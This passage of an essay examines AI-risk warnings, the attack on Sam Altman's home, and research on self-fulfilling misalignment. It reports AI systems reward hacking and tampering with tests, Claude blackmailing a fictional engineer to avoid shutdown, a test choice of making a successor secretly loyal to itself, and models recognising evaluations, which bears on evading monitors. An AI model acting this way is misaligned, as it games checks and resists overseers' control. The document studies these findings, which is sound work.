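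Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted more emphasis on safety research. Yoshua Bengio, who is worried, has no major AI company to promote, while his fellow pioneer Yann LeCun runs one worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. People have also given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

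His other main argument is that Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, when he had no AI company and no job in technology, so he could hardly have invented it to sell Claude.

Some of this evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, whom he presents as independent, had worked at Google for a decade before he resigned to speak freely. A sincere belief can also be useful to the person who holds it. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful AI, which established companies could have afforded more easily than small ones. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. This suggests that OpenAI wanted rules it found acceptable, rather than as much regulation as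 possible.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says he thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who create machines that nobody else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. He objects more to how they frame the whole debate than to their probabilities. Proof that Amodei is sincere would not answer this criticism, because Ball does not accuse him of lying.

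But Ball also blames the industry for imposing the story of extinction, even though he mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man worked for an AI company. More accurately, the companies adopted a story from outsiders and gave it far more publicity. Whether they profit from it is a separate matter. The jump in Anthropic's share price when it announced its delay suggests that caution can be good for business, but it isn't evidence that the company delayed for that reason.

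Even honest warnings can lose people's trust. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking attention. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, which gave people who remembered the episode a reason to doubt later warnings.

Exaggerated anecdotes are a problem too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out robots, and tricked him by claiming to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls this version "wildly misleading". A researcher had suggested hiring a worker and used the website on the model's behalf, though GPT-4 did come up with the lie about its eyesight.

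Nobody seems to have measured how much such episodes reduce trust. The closest evidence is about tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But people learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right, while a warning about superintelligence may stay unresolved for decades. Trust in it could last longer than it should, or disappear before anyone knows whether the warning was right.

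### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack, the suspect had told the makers of a podcast that he thought AI would probably end the human race. It also describes a manifesto that listed AI leaders to kill. Groups that campaign against developing superintelligence condemned the attack.

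Abrams argues that apocalyptic language makes such violence more likely. People who think the end is near may accept greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares this with how the Islamic State used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality, and how white supremacists attack infrastructure to hasten society's collapse. She also discusses the Zizians, a small cult-like group connected with six deaths. Its leader came from the rationalist community and believed that violence was justified to stop AI, though Abrams notes that the leader does not represent that community.

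Abrams holds company leaders partly responsible. They warn of disaster while continuing to build the technology, which gives the public reason to be afraid but not to feel protected. She wants them to remain open about the risks but speak soberly and stick to facts.

Defenders of the warnings answer that almost everyone who hears them stays peaceful, and one of Abrams's own figures supports this. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone, so apocalyptic belief by itself is a very poor predictor of violence. Defenders also ask what someone who honestly believes there is a 25% chance of human extinction is supposed to say. Asking people to rely on facts and not fear doesn't help much when they disagree about whether the frightening claim is a fact.

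A rare effect could still matter. If warnings reached 100 million people and pushed one in 10 million of them towards violence, there would be ten attackers, and no survey would detect the change in public opinion. Experiments give Abrams's concern a little support. Nathan Kalmoe reported in 2014 that political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. He measured attitudes, not actions, and the messages were not about AI or the end of the world.

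A few cases are not enough to show whether the language caused the violence. The suspect's beliefs about AI probably affected his choice of target, but nobody can tell from the outside whether he would have been violent without them. Speakers give up little by describing a danger without presenting particular people as murderers, or by offering frightened listeners something lawful to do, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book. Research on efficacy suggests that offering something lawful to do might help, though that research has not been about preventing violence.

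### What AI models learn from stories about AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. Companies then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Suppose somebody tells the model it is an AI whose owners are about to shut it down. In many of the stories it was trained on, an AI in that position fights back. If post-training did not cover a situation like this, the model may imitate those stories and resist, even if it has nothing resembling a wish to survive.

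Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner, who entered the field partly because of Yudkowsky's novel, now studies the possibility at Google DeepMind. He has noticed that AI systems misbehave in ways very similar to what people had predicted online. He admits that the predictions may simply have been good, or that researchers may find only what they are looking for. He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was probably real.

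Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test in January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents about a Claude that often did this and another about a Claude that never did. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it. The researchers then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other.

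The documents about a cheating Claude raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. Another model showed a similar pattern, but in one of the smaller models the documents about a cheating Claude did not increase cheating. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, and greatly weakened the rest. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and said they had used an unusually large amount of text.

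The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", used these results in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to answer readers who feared that the scenario might cause what it described. They thought that post-training influenced a model's values much more than pretraining did, and that one more story would make almost no difference. They added that if stories did turn out to matter, companies could remove them from the training data or add a million stories about AI that behaves well. They also argued that people have already failed if they depend on what strangers have written about AI to keep a superintelligence safe.

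*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment to vary text about AI from the start of pretraining. It compared four fairly small models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with stories about evil robots and similar characters. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the data. For one model, these documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well.

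The models then answered thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one question, based on a passage in "AI 2027", the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
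|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. Good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices to 9%. Bad examples raised it from 45% to 51%, which is about what a model would score by picking answers at random, and the rise did not extend to other situations. The benefit of filtering is harder to interpret, because the filter removed a lot of neutral writing about AI along with the writing about AI villains.

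Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps it had learned to recognise misbehaviour better, which made it easier to train away. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

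Reviewers accepted *Alignment Pretraining* for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but it has important limits. The models were far weaker than the best commercial ones, and they only chose between two written answers, which doesn't show how they would act over a long task. Their post-training was also much simpler than a large company's. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

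The experiment also suggests that a single author has little effect. It added more than five billion tokens, or pieces of words, of text about bad AI, which raised misaligned choices by at most six percentage points. If a long scenario has 50,000 tokens, that is as much text as 100,000 scenarios. A famous story gets copied and discussed, so its share of the training data is larger than its length suggests, but it is very unlikely to be 100,000 times larger.

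Anthropic has reported evidence from more capable models. In 2025 tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training had not prepared Claude for such situations, so it fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test, an earlier Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

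This doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version of Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail anyone. Anthropic was less careful in public, saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company had chosen the training text, and by its own account its safety training had left the gap. Another of its remedies, conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, almost eliminated the misbehaviour in tests without changing what Claude had read in pretraining.

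Novelists and campaigners therefore have little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI, since companies can add better examples to their training data much more easily than the rest of the world can avoid the subject. Tice and colleagues found that their method lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, a small drop that might still deter a company in close competition.

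Technical writing about how to catch a misbehaving model may need more care. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4 recognised it was being tested in less than 10% of some evaluations, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, said so in more than 80%. Anthropic had trained the newer model on many artificial scenarios resembling its tests, which probably contributed more to the jump than public warnings did. But a model can also learn about monitoring from published research. Alek Westover of Redwood Research suggests leaving descriptions of security measures out of the training data. A model trying to evade those measures would then have to work them out for itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch.
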